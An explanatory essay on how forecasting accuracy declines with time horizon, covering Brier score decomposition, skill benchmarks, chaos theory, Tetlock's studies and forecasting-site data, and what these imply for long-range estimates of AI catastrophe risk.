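# How forecasting accuracy falls with distance in time, and what this means for estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100

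## What it means for a forecast to lose accuracy with distance

Forecasting researchers compare the probabilities people state with what later happens, and they generally find that accuracy falls as the event lies further in the future. This finding has become part of a dispute over estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, for example, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. A common objection to such estimates is that nobody forecasts decades ahead better than chance, so the numbers carry no information. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more narrowly, in *AI existential risk probabilities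 are too unreliable to inform policy*, that nobody can measure skill at forecasting an event so rare, so distant and so unlike anything before it.

Researchers who study world politics have the same disagreement. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe one camp that considers long-range forecasting futile and another that expects pockets of predictability. They scored some 25-year forecasts to see which view held up better. Interpreting such results requires knowing what "accuracy" and "chance" mean in them, because both words have several meanings.

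### Scoring a set of forecasts

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date by which its outcome is known. A forecast made in 1997 about borders in 2022 has a horizon of 25 years, and one made at the end of 2022 about the end of 2100 has a horizon of 78 years.

The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. We can learn very little from a single score, because events with a 90% chance still fail to happen one time in ten. Researchers therefore average over many forecasts.

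Most of what follows uses an invented example. A forecaster answers 100 questions, each asking whether a particular border will change within 25 years, and 20 of the borders change. She gives 20 of the borders a 60% chance of changing, and 10 of those change. She gives the other 80 a 10% chance, and 10 of those change as well. Her average Brier score is 0.14.

That score mixes two abilities, which Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which the events happen. Our forecaster does fairly well here: her 60% borders changed 50% of the time and her 10% borders changed 12.5% of the time. Discrimination is how well she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Her average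 probability was 35% for the borders that changed and about 16% for those that stayed put, which is some discrimination but not a lot. (For comparison, the specialists on nuclear weapons in the study by Tetlock and colleagues gave an average of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9% to the others.)

People can have one of these abilities and entirely lack the other. If she had answered 20% to all 100 questions, her calibration would have been perfect, but she would have shown no discrimination.

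### What the score is made of

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

To calculate the calibration error, forecasts are grouped by stated probability. The error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened, weighted by group size. Resolution is the same weighted average, but of the squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happened. It is large when the forecaster has sorted the cases into groups in which the event happened at very different rates. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. For the border forecaster, the calibration error is 0.0025, the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the resolution is 0.0225, so the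 score is again 0.0025 + 0.16 − 0.0225 = 0.14. The nuclear specialists' average score across all horizons splits in the same way into 0.002 + 0.078 − 0.046 = 0.034.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* sets out a more intuitive way to see the terms. Suppose someone corrects the border forecaster's numbers after the fact, replacing her 60% with 50% and her 10% with 12.5%. The corrected forecasts would score 0.1375. The improvement, 0.0025, is her calibration error. Her resolution is the difference between 0.1375 and 0.16, the score of someone who gives the base rate every time.

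The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistician can always correct calibration in this way, but that no such correction improves resolution. Correcting calibration requires a set of forecasts whose outcomes are known. Collecting one takes a season or two for daily rain forecasts, but nobody has one for forecasts 75 years ahead.

The uncertainty term is the one that complicates comparisons between horizons, because it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster. Among the 25-year questions in the data of Tetlock and colleagues, 5 of the 42 about nuclear status (12%) and 9 of the 40 about borders (23%) ended in a change. The uncertainty term is the share that changed multiplied by the share that didn't, which gives 0.10 for the nuclear questions and 0.17 for the border questions. A forecaster who moves from the nuclear questions to the border questions therefore starts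 with a score about 0.07 worse, regardless of skill.

A difference in base rates can distort a comparison of Brier scores. If a forecaster flags 70% of the cases that will change and 10% of those that won't, whatever the base rate, and gives well-calibrated probabilities to both flagged and unflagged cases, her Brier score is 0.077 at a base rate of 12% and 0.115 at a base rate of 23%. The second score is about 50% higher, although she is equally good at telling the cases apart.

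A longer horizon has the same effect on a fixed list of questions, because it gives events more time to happen. Of the border questions, 10% had ended in a change after 5 years, 13% after 10 and 23% after 25. A forecaster who knew only those frequencies would have had a Brier score of 0.09 at 5 years and 0.17 at 25. Error on such questions should therefore rise with the horizon, even for forecasters whose insight does not fade.

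### How yearly risks add up

Questions of the form "will this happen before 2100?" ask for a cumulative probability, the chance that an event happens at least once before a given date. It depends on the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is a constant f, the world gets through one year without the event with probability 1 − f and through T years with probability (1 − f)^T. The cumulative probability is what remains:

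1 − (1 − f)^T

A hazard of 1% a year compounds to a 63.4% chance over 100 years, an example Tetlock and colleagues use for nuclear war. They also describe two shortcuts people take instead of compounding, which are adding up the yearly risks to get 100%, which is too high, and averaging them to get 1%, which is far too low. Experiments have repeatedly found that people estimate too low.

The formula also shows how an error too small to notice over a short period can become large over a long one. Suppose the true hazard is 1% a year and a forecaster believes it is 0.5%. On a one-year question, her error adds 0.000025 to her expected Brier score, which is too little for any tournament to detect. On a hundred-year question, she will say 39% when the right answer is 63%, which adds about 0.06. If she had believed the hazard was 2%, she would have said 87%.

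All of this assumes a constant hazard, but the hazard will often change. A risk of 1% a year that lasts for a decade and then disappears adds up to 9.6% over the century, rather than the 63.4% it would reach if it lasted all 100 years. When the hazard varies, one calculates the cumulative probability by multiplying together each year's chance of avoiding the event and subtracting the product from 1. However the hazard varies, the cumulative probability cannot fall as the deadline moves out, so a person who gives 10% for the next five years must give at least 10% for the next ten.

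The uncertainty term peaks at 0.25, when the base rate is 50%, and shrinks as the base rate rises further. Very distant questions can therefore be very easy. For example, an event with a hazard of 5% a year is 99.4% likely to happen within a century, so the uncertainty term is only 0.006.

### Better than which chance?

Raw scores depend heavily on the questions, so researchers compare them with the score of a benchmark forecast, a simple rule that a forecaster should beat. Skill is the improvement over that benchmark, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the benchmark's. A skill of 0 means no improvement, and a negative figure means the rule did better. The border forecaster's score of 0.14 gives her three quite different levels of skill, depending on which benchmark is used.

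| Benchmark forecast | Its Brier score in the invented case (base rate 20%) | Her skill against it | Its score on the 25-year nuclear questions | Its score on the 25-year border questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 44% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "No change" (0% for everything) | 0.20 | 30% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| The base rate | 0.16 | 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.17 |

A colleague who scored 0.18 on the same questions would beat the 50% guess comfortably and "no change" narrowly, but would lose to the base rate. Whether he is better than chance depends on which of these three benchmarks "chance" means, and people who argue about long-range forecasting rarely specify one.

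For events that seldom happen, a 50% guess is very easy to beat. Anyone who knows that most borders don't change will beat it, so doing so at 25 years is weak evidence of foresight. The base rate is much harder to beat, and in one respect unfairly so. Tetlock and colleagues point out that their base-rate rule used frequencies nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997, when the forecasters gave their answers. A forecaster who only ties with that rule has still made a useful and correct guess about how often the world would change.

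Chance has other meanings too. The US Climate Prediction Center measures its outlooks against a randomly selected forecast, according to its *Skill Score Explanation*. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites a large geopolitical tournament in which forecasters were on the right side of 50% on 75% of days, compared with 47% by chance. Random guessing is usually a poor standard, according to *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain for scoring forecasts of any kind. It recommends using the long-run average or a forecast of "no change" instead.

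When the base rate rises from 12% to 23%, the raw error of the forecaster who spots 70% of the changes rises by half. But her skill, measured against the base rate, also rises, from 27% to 35%.

Skill also has weaknesses. One is that the base rate depends on which cases the researcher includes. Of the 21 candidates that Tetlock and colleagues asked about in 1997, two (Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers by 2022, a base rate of nearly 10%. If the researcher instead includes all 200 or so of the world's states, the base rate drops to 1%, and predicting "no change" for every state gets a Brier score of 0.01. When events are this rare, a rule that contains no knowledge of any particular country gets a very good Brier score, and so does everyone who roughly agrees with it.

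A forecaster's measured skill also depends on how the questions are worded. Rewording half of the border questions to ask whether a border will stay the same moves the pooled base rate to about 50%. The forecaster's score does not change, but her benchmark becomes 0.25 and her measured skill rises sharply. Merkle and Hartman raise this difficulty for tournaments that mix topics, where a base rate of "yes" across elections, epidemics and share prices has no real meaning. The same difficulty arises when comparing short-range questions on one subject with long-range questions on another.

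Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, cautions that a perfect score requires certainty about every outcome, which no one could have had. A skill of 12.5% therefore does not mean that the forecaster achieved an eighth of what was possible. He also warns that small samples bias the measure, which matters here because long-range studies tend to have them. Two equally good systems should show a skill of 0, but in a simple case with forecasts of a quantity rather than a probability, the expected figure is −11% when each system makes 20 forecasts.

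### Error, skill and usefulness

The claim that accuracy falls with distance can thus be about raw error, and on questions with rising base rates it will often be true for reasons that have little to do with forecasters. The claim that skill falls to the level of chance is stronger. It requires a named benchmark and enough resolved forecasts to distinguish zero skill from a small positive amount. Where no such forecasts exist, as with extinction, skill has not been measured, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain, but this does not show that it is zero.

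Whether anyone should ignore a probability is a separate question, because it depends on the decision they are making. *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is high quality but almost useless. Fog forecasts at an airport are nearly the opposite. Missing fog can do so much harm that forecasters may be right to predict it too often and accept a bad Brier score. An insurer that knows only how many houses in a thousand burn down each year, and cannot tell which are at higher risk, has zero skill against the base rate but can still set its premiums.

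A forecast can also fail to be useful for reasons that no score measures. Narayanan and Kapoor object partly because a government has to justify burdensome restrictions to people who may reasonably reject the estimate behind them, and a good track record on other questions would not by itself provide that justification.

How much forecasting error matters to a decision depends on the probability at which the decision would change. Suppose a precaution would entirely prevent a disaster and costs 1% as much as the damage. It is worth taking whenever the probability of the disaster exceeds 1%, so a forecaster who cannot tell 5% from 20% is still accurate enough for this decision. But if one forecaster estimates 0.38% and another estimates 3%, the decision depends on which of them one believes.

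## Theory: why predictability fades, and why it fades at different rates

Forecasters infer the future from the present and the past. If conditions today have little bearing on conditions in 2100, even perfect knowledge of today won't help much. How fast the connection between present and future weakens depends on the process being forecast, and a very simple model can show how large the differences can be.

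### Noise that accumulates

Suppose a variable, such as a country's unemployment rate, fluctuates around a fixed average. Each year it keeps a fraction r of the previous year's deviation from that average, and a random shock then pushes it up or down. After two years r² of today's deviation is left, and after h years r^h. The rest of the deviation comes from shocks that have not happened yet, so the best forecast is the average plus r^h times today's deviation. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) uses this rule as its introductory example. The correlation between today's value and the value h years later is also r^h.

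| Fraction kept each year (r) | Correlation after 1 year | After 5 years | After 25 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.0004 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Over one year, 0.9 and 0.98 look much alike. Over 25 years, one leaves almost nothing and the other leaves a good deal.

For a yes-or-no question, suppose the shocks follow a bell curve and a forecaster knows only that the variable is above its average today. With r = 0.98, the chance that it will be above average in 25 years is 71%. If she forecasts 71%, her expected Brier score is 0.21, a skill of 17% relative to guessing 50%. At 75 years, the chance is 57% and her skill is 2%. With r = 0.5, the chance falls to 51% after five years.

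In this model, if a forecaster correctly gives today's value less weight as the horizon lengthens, her error never exceeds that of someone who always predicts the average. If she predicts today's value instead, she can do much worse. With r = 0.5, her squared error after five years is nearly double that of predicting the average. Forecasters can therefore do worse than a simple benchmark at long range because they give today's value too much weight, even when it still contains some information about the future.

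When r is exactly 1, the effects of past shocks never fade, and the variable has no average to return to. Today's value is still the best available forecast at every horizon, but its typical error grows without limit. The error grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is twice as large after 20 years as after five.

### Small errors that grow

In the persistence model, a mistake in measuring today's value shrinks along with the deviation, but in some systems mistakes grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this when he compared a rerun of a computer simulation with the original printout and found that tiny rounding errors had grown until they dominated the result (*Chaos at fifty*, Physics Today). *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) showed that slightly different starting points can lead to considerably different states even when the equations contain no randomness.

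Errors in such a system grow exponentially while they are small. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) reports that studies with large atmospheric models generally put the doubling time at two to four days. An error that doubles every three days is about ten times as large after ten days and a thousand times as large after thirty. Measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely would therefore extend forecasts by only ten days. Errors stop growing when the forecast is no better than a realistic state of the atmosphere picked at random.

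Lorenz thought better instruments could not keep pushing the limit back ten days at a time, because weather models cannot represent the smallest motions of the air. Errors in those motions reach full size within a fraction of a day and then disturb the larger patterns. After about a day, they produce errors of roughly one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, which then double every three days. He concluded that day-to-day weather cannot be predicted more than a few weeks ahead. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives the general condition for such a limit: errors spread from small scales to large ones and double faster at smaller scales. Each refinement of the measurements then extends the forecast by less than the one before, so the total gain is limited, much as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 2.

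*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 estimate by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Later simulations gave limits of about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim then challenged the limit. They used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to work backwards from the weather that followed 732 starting times in 2020 to the starting conditions that would have predicted it best. Small adjustments to the recorded conditions cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a subset of 61 cases that they adjusted over a longer window, the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days. But this required knowing the outcome, and nobody can yet find such starting conditions in advance.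 Part of the gain also came from compensating for GraphCast's own flaws, since at four days the adjustments reduced error by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in another model. The theoretical limit now looks less secure, but working forecasters are no better off, even in a field with known physics and new test cases every day.

### Why some things stay predictable

Lorenz also explained the limit in general terms. Because nobody can measure the present perfectly, the predictability of anything that does not repeat itself exactly must eventually decay to zero, whatever the method. But he added that the theory does not determine how fast this happens. He suggested that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred.

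One reason predictability can fade slowly is that some parts of a system change slowly. Sea surface temperature changes more slowly than the weather above it, so it may give some indication of average conditions long after daily weather has become unpredictable. Similarly, slow changes in the oceans, land and ice drive long-term climate trends. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) gives this as one reason climate models can be accurate over decades despite atmospheric chaos.

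Physical constraints can make even longer-range forecasts accurate. Lorenz remarked that anyone can make an excellent forecast a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age will not have begun. Ice sheets almost certainly won't form that fast. He meant excellent compared with the very long-run average, which includes the ice ages. The forecast has no skill compared with a forecast of "no change", because the two are the same.

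Stable equilibria also make prediction easier, though the correlations in the table don't show this. If a thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees, a deviation of half a degree this morning doesn't help predict the temperature next month, but 20 degrees is still a very good forecast.

Trends are useful to forecasters for as long as they last, but errors in estimating them compound. A quantity that grows by 2% a year is 4.4 times as large after 75 years, while one that grows by 2.5% is 6.4 times as large. A forecaster who can't tell these rates apart will correctly predict a large increase but badly misjudge its size.

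### Lock-in and changes in the process

Some processes are unpredictable early on and very predictable later. The standard mathematical example is an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls always settles at some value, but before the first draw every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If the urn is half red after 100 draws, the final share will very probably lie between 40% and 60%, because later draws change the share much less than early ones.

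Lorenz considered the possibility that the Earth has two or more stable climates and that chance determines which one prevails. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* describes a similar possibility for human institutions and values, which may settle into one of several equilibria and then rarely leave it. Someone who knew which features of a society behave this way could influence them while they were still malleable, but we may understand societies too poorly to identify them.

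The process itself may also change, and then a rule that fitted the past can fail without warning. Lorenz gives the example of climate models that use the Earth's temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects. Scientists took all their standard measurements in a warm period between ice ages, and the relationship may be different during an ice age. More data from the warm period would make the fitted rule more precise without making it more reliable outside that period.

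### How far ahead economists can forecast

Economic forecasters also have long track records, and these show that they can predict only a short way ahead. Breitung and Knüppel examined the average forecasts of a panel of professionals for the G7 countries and the euro area, mostly from 1996 to 2016. They tested how many quarters ahead the forecasts still beat a constant prediction equal to the variable's average. For quarterly GDP growth, the median limit across countries was 1.5 quarters on one statistical test and 2 on the other. For yearly inflation, it was 3 quarters on both.

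Even the inflation figure overstates how far ahead forecasters can predict, because inflation over the year that ends three quarters from now includes the current quarter, about which they already know something. In *The trouble with predictions* (2018), a shorter account of the same work, Breitung and Knüppel infer that forecasts of quarterly inflation are probably informative only for the current quarter.

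This isn't necessarily a law about economies. The tests can miss a weak signal, particularly in small samples, and they apply only to the methods these forecasters used. They also assume that the average stays the same. When Breitung and Knüppel put back the years in which Japan made large changes to its value-added tax, inflation forecasts there became informative at least six quarters ahead, the longest horizon they tested. Governments usually announce such changes well in advance, so forecasters knew about the shock before it arrived.

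The limit also applies to the economy's growth rate, not its size. An economy that is twice the size of another this year will be roughly twice its size next year, whatever happens to growth. For quantities that drift like this, almost any sensible forecast beats the long-run average, so Breitung and Knüppel recommend testing forecasts of changes in the quantity instead.

Professional forecasters seem to understand much of this. In 2016 their longer-range forecasts of US inflation settled at around 2.3%, almost exactly the average for the period. They had little to say about which way inflation would move, and they did not claim to know more.

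### Tarsney's model of fading influence

Tarsney uses the same mathematics to assess longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very distant future. One objection is that those effects are too hard to predict. In response, Tarsney asks how fast predictable influence would have to fade for the objection to succeed.

In the model, an action slightly raises the probability that the world is in some good state, such as containing an intelligent civilisation, a thousand years from now. That advantage lasts until a "nullifying event" makes the earlier difference irrelevant. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the action helped to save, or a new civilisation could arise where the old one had died out. The key parameter is the yearly rate of such events. Tarsney calls it r, but here λ avoids confusion with the persistence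 fraction. The chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−λt), and the action's expected value is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−λt) dt

where p is the increase in probability and v(t) is the value per year of being in the good state. The exponential term plays the part of r^h in the persistence model: a λ of 0.02 a year corresponds to keeping a fraction 0.98.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health with spending it on preventing human extinction, under assumptions deliberately unfavourable to the second option. Thornley reports in *Summary*, a digest of Tarsney's paper, that if humanity eventually settles other star systems, preventing extinction has the higher expected value as long as λ is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years on average. If humanity stays on Earth, the threshold is about 0.000000012, or one event in 83 million years. Less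 pessimistic assumptions about the power of the intervention and the size of the future population raise the Earth-bound threshold to 0.006. Which option has the higher expected value can therefore depend on assumptions that nobody can check.

Uncertainty about λ makes influence fade more slowly than it would at the average rate. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.001. After 500 years, the chance that no nullifying event has happened is 30%, compared with 0.5% if the rate were known to be halfway between the two. The longer the world goes without such an event, the more likely it is that the rate is low, as a note in the published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* explains. Over 75 years the effect is much smaller, with a 58% chance under uncertainty and 45% at the known rate.

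The model describes how long the effects of an action last, not how well anyone can forecast an event. It also takes the rate of fading as an input. *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an informal essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that forecasting skill itself decays exponentially. It proposes estimating the rate separately in each field by plotting the scores of resolved forecasts against their horizons.

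### Does complexity rule out long-range forecasts?

Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015), in a passage Tarsney quotes, that there is no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years out, apart from the "excruciatingly obvious" and some lucky hits. They attribute this to the "butterfly dynamics of nonlinear systems", and add that the accuracy of experts in Tetlock's earlier research declined toward chance five years out.

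Tarsney replies that accuracy in those data fell toward chance but was still significantly above it. The theoretical half of the argument is also weaker than it looks. Chaos guarantees that predictability runs out eventually, but the butterfly effect that prevents us from forecasting rain three weeks ahead doesn't prevent us from predicting that January will be colder than July. To show that ten years is too far ahead to forecast politics, one would need to know how fast errors grow in the particular variable being forecast. Tetlock and colleagues later looked for differences in how fast errors grow by choosing slow-changing variables for their 25-year forecasts.

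The sceptics can fairly reply, though, that meteorologists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, while nobody has anything comparable for societies. And slow variables are easy to forecast mainly because they usually change little. People most want to know when they will change a lot, and a forecaster who has correctly predicted "no change" for decades may have no skill at predicting that. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which questions count, since the sceptics dismiss as obvious some of the forecasts that their opponents cite as successes.

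### Where AI fits

We cannot determine from theory which kind of process AI development is. If progress depends mostly on steadily accumulating computing power and research, it may follow a trend that forecasters can extrapolate for a long time. If it depends on a few early choices by companies and governments, it may resemble the urn, with outcomes that are hard to foresee now and to change later. And if AI systems take over much of the research that improves them, the process itself may change, and relationships fitted to earlier years may fail, as they might in an ice age.

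A few more years of data would not settle the matter either. Suppose some yearly measure relevant to AI risk followed the persistence model, and researchers wanted to know whether it keeps 90% or 98% of its deviation each year. By the usual statistical formula, they would need about 120 years of observations to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence. Yet the correlation between values 75 years apart would be 0.0004 at the 90% rate and 0.22 at the 98% rate.

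## Tournaments and forecasting platforms: horizons from days to five years

Researchers can't work out from theory how fast forecasters lose accuracy on questions about politics and society, so they have to measure it. Most of their data come from forecasts that resolved within five years, because longer ones take too long to check. The best-known results come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from political experts for about twenty years, starting in 1984. People sometimes cite his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, as proof that experts' five-year forecasts are no better than chance.

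### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock recruited people whose work involved some forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and kept their answers anonymous. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives figures of about 280 experts and 28,000 predictions. A review of *Superforecasting* gives 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. The second count of predictions is probably so much higher because most questions had three possible answers, and the experts gave a probability for each.

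On average, Tetlock asked each expert about 17 variables in each of four countries, two inside the expert's speciality and two outside it. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's GDP growth will be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated the likelihood of each answer from 0 to 10. Tetlock posed many of the questions at two horizons. For instance, he asked which party would lead the legislature after the next election and after the next two, and how inflation would move over two years and over five. He also ran special exercises on subjects such as the Gulf War, the euro and the share prices of technology companies.

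He compared the answers with several benchmarks, including random guessing, a simple rule that predicted more of the same, and statistical models fitted to past data, which were the most demanding. In Gardner and Tetlock's summary, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than the simple rule, and the statistical models beat everyone. Experts who drew on many kinds of evidence and expressed doubt did better than random guessing, and sometimes better than the simple rule, while those who relied on one big idea did worse than random guessing.

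The experts were also overconfident. According to the review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events they said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of those they called certain did not.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the study may have been too hard on experts, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. One reason to agree is that the chimpanzee, which stands for random guessing, benefited from the knowledge of whoever divided the plausible growth rates into three ranges. Without those ranges, a person who knew no economics might guess a growth rate of 40%.

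### How far accuracy fell

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a post for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, shows how much accuracy declined by listing the book's average scores at two ranges. "Short" means one or two years, and "long" usually means three to five, plus a few longer forecasts that had already come due. The scores are the calibration error and resolution from Murphy's formula. The last column subtracts calibration error from resolution, which gives the forecasters' lead over someone who states the base rate every time.

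| Forecasters and range | Calibration error | Resolution | Lead over the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their own field, short | 0.023 | 0.027 | +0.004 |
| In their own field, long | 0.026 | 0.021 | −0.005 |
| Outside their field, short | 0.024 | 0.023 | −0.001 |
| Outside their field, long | 0.020 | 0.021 | +0.001 |

These differences are small. The specialists' probabilities typically missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points at short range and about 16 at long range. By Tetlock's conversion, their forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at long range.

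The specialists were barely ahead of the base rate after one or two years and fell slightly behind it within five, so they did fall below chance if chance means the base rate. But they could still tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, an ability called resolution, and they kept more than three-quarters of it.

They did, however, lose their advantage over people from other fields, whose long-range resolution was also 0.021. That advantage was small even at short range. Gardner and Tetlock suggest that an attentive reader of a good newspaper already knows most of what helps in political forecasting, and that a doctorate or professorship adds very little.

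We can't extrapolate much from two points, because different curves fit them equally well. Suppose the short-range forecasts were for a year and a half ahead on average, and the long-range ones for four years. A straight line through the specialists' two resolution scores reaches zero at about 13 years. But if resolution falls by a constant fraction each year, it halves about every seven years and never reaches zero. At 25 years, it would still be about a tenth of the short-range score.

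### From "toward chance" to "chance"

Tetlock is partly responsible for the popular version of his findings. He and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* that accuracy declined with distance, "approaching the dart-throwing-chimpanzee level three to five years out". Readers could easily take this to mean that experts had reached that level, especially if they already knew the chimpanzee joke, which the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and other newspapers had repeated.

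In the same chapter, Tetlock complains that people garbled his finding that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of his questions. They turned it into the claim that all expert forecasts are useless, which he calls nonsense. Even the editors who published Gardner and Tetlock's essay introduced it by saying that experts are terrible at prediction "by any reasonable standard". Muehlhauser had also heard that accuracy declined toward chance at five years, but he found the differences smaller than he had assumed.

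In their 2024 paper on long-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues say that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts in the original study had done. The study did find that specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, and to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. It also found that accuracy fell with distance in time, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the variable. But they write that it "presented no data bearing directly on" whether forecasting more than three or five years ahead is futile. When the book came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones.

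This fits poorly with the tone of *Superforecasting*, which uses the decline in accuracy over five years to support a much broader claim about ten-year forecasts. It was fair to say in 2015 that nobody had good evidence of skill at forecasting politics ten years ahead, but hardly anyone had tested for it.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next large study covered much shorter horizons. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament between five teams. One team, Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and identified the first superforecasters. The questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%, according to AI Impacts. Most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months.

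Muehlhauser's post for Open Philanthropy reproduces a chart of accuracy by horizon from the project's unpublished report on its fourth year. The chart covers yes-or-no questions from the second to the fourth year and uses a measure of discrimination called the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means the forecaster ranked every pair correctly.

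The border forecaster from the earlier example gave 60% to half of the borders that changed and to an eighth of those that didn't, and 10% to all the others. If each border that changed is paired with each one that didn't, she gave the higher probability to the border that changed in 44% of pairs, and the same probability to both in another 50%. Ties count half, so her AUC is 0.44 + 0.25 = 0.69. Halving all her probabilities wouldn't change her AUC, because it depends only on the ranking, so a forecaster can have a good AUC and very poor calibration.

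Just before questions closed, both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters had an AUC close to 1. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters were at roughly 0.5, while superforecasters were still well above that and did about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser cautiously infers that the superforecasters' accuracy might have declined "fairly slowly" if the questions had run for much longer.

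The chart ends after about a year, so it is weak support for that inference. Few of the project's questions stayed open that long, and those that did may have been unusual. The project also selected the superforecasters for their accuracy on the same kind of question, so their results are weak evidence about forecasters in general, or about how superforecasters would do on other kinds of question.

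After about a year, the ordinary forecasters could barely distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't, while the experts in Tetlock's earlier study still had some ability to do so after three to five years. The volunteers may have known less than the experts, but the questions also differed. The organisers left out questions with obvious answers, which almost anyone can get right. If they had added a hundred questions about whether Switzerland would invade a neighbour or the US would hold its next election on schedule, the AUC at 375 days would have risen sharply without any improvement in forecasting skill. The horizon at which forecasters do no better than chance therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions.

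### Two public forecasting sites

Public forecasting sites hold tens of thousands of resolved forecasts, some made more than five years ahead. Two independent analyses used data from PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, and Metaculus, which opened in 2015. Both sites mainly attract hobbyists. On PredictionBook, any user can write a question and any user can judge the outcome. Metaculus has stricter rules and moderators who decide the outcome, but the analysts could get only its community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent answers.

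niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook. Half of them looked less than about four months ahead, and fewer than a quarter looked more than a year ahead. niplav first put all the forecasts from each site together, then compared whole questions with one another, and finally compared earlier and later forecasts on the same question. In the table, a positive correlation means that error was greater at longer range.

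| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts together | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Questions with one another | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Forecasts on the same question | Earlier forecasts generally worse | Earlier forecasts generally worse |

The correlations in the first two rows are close to zero. Across all forecasts, the average Brier score rose by about 0.005 with each extra year of range on Metaculus and fell by about 0.003 on PredictionBook. Both trends are statistically significant by the usual tests, but those tests treat every forecast as independent, and the Metaculus forecasts came from only 557 questions. When niplav compared the Metaculus questions with one another, the correlation could easily have been due to chance.

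On the same question, however, forecasters generally did worse the earlier they answered. The average error rose by 0.003 for each day earlier on Metaculus, and by about 0.0025 on PredictionBook for questions with at least ten forecasts. These rates can't hold for long, because a year out they would give Brier scores near or above 1, the worst possible score. It is believable that earlier forecasts are less accurate, but these rates are little help in estimating the error of forecasts made years ahead.

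niplav also tried to estimate when forecasts become no better than a 50% guess. Depending on the curve and the site, the answers for all forecasts together ranged from less than a day to 18 years. niplav warns against believing these numbers too much, and a method that gives such different answers hasn't really measured anything.

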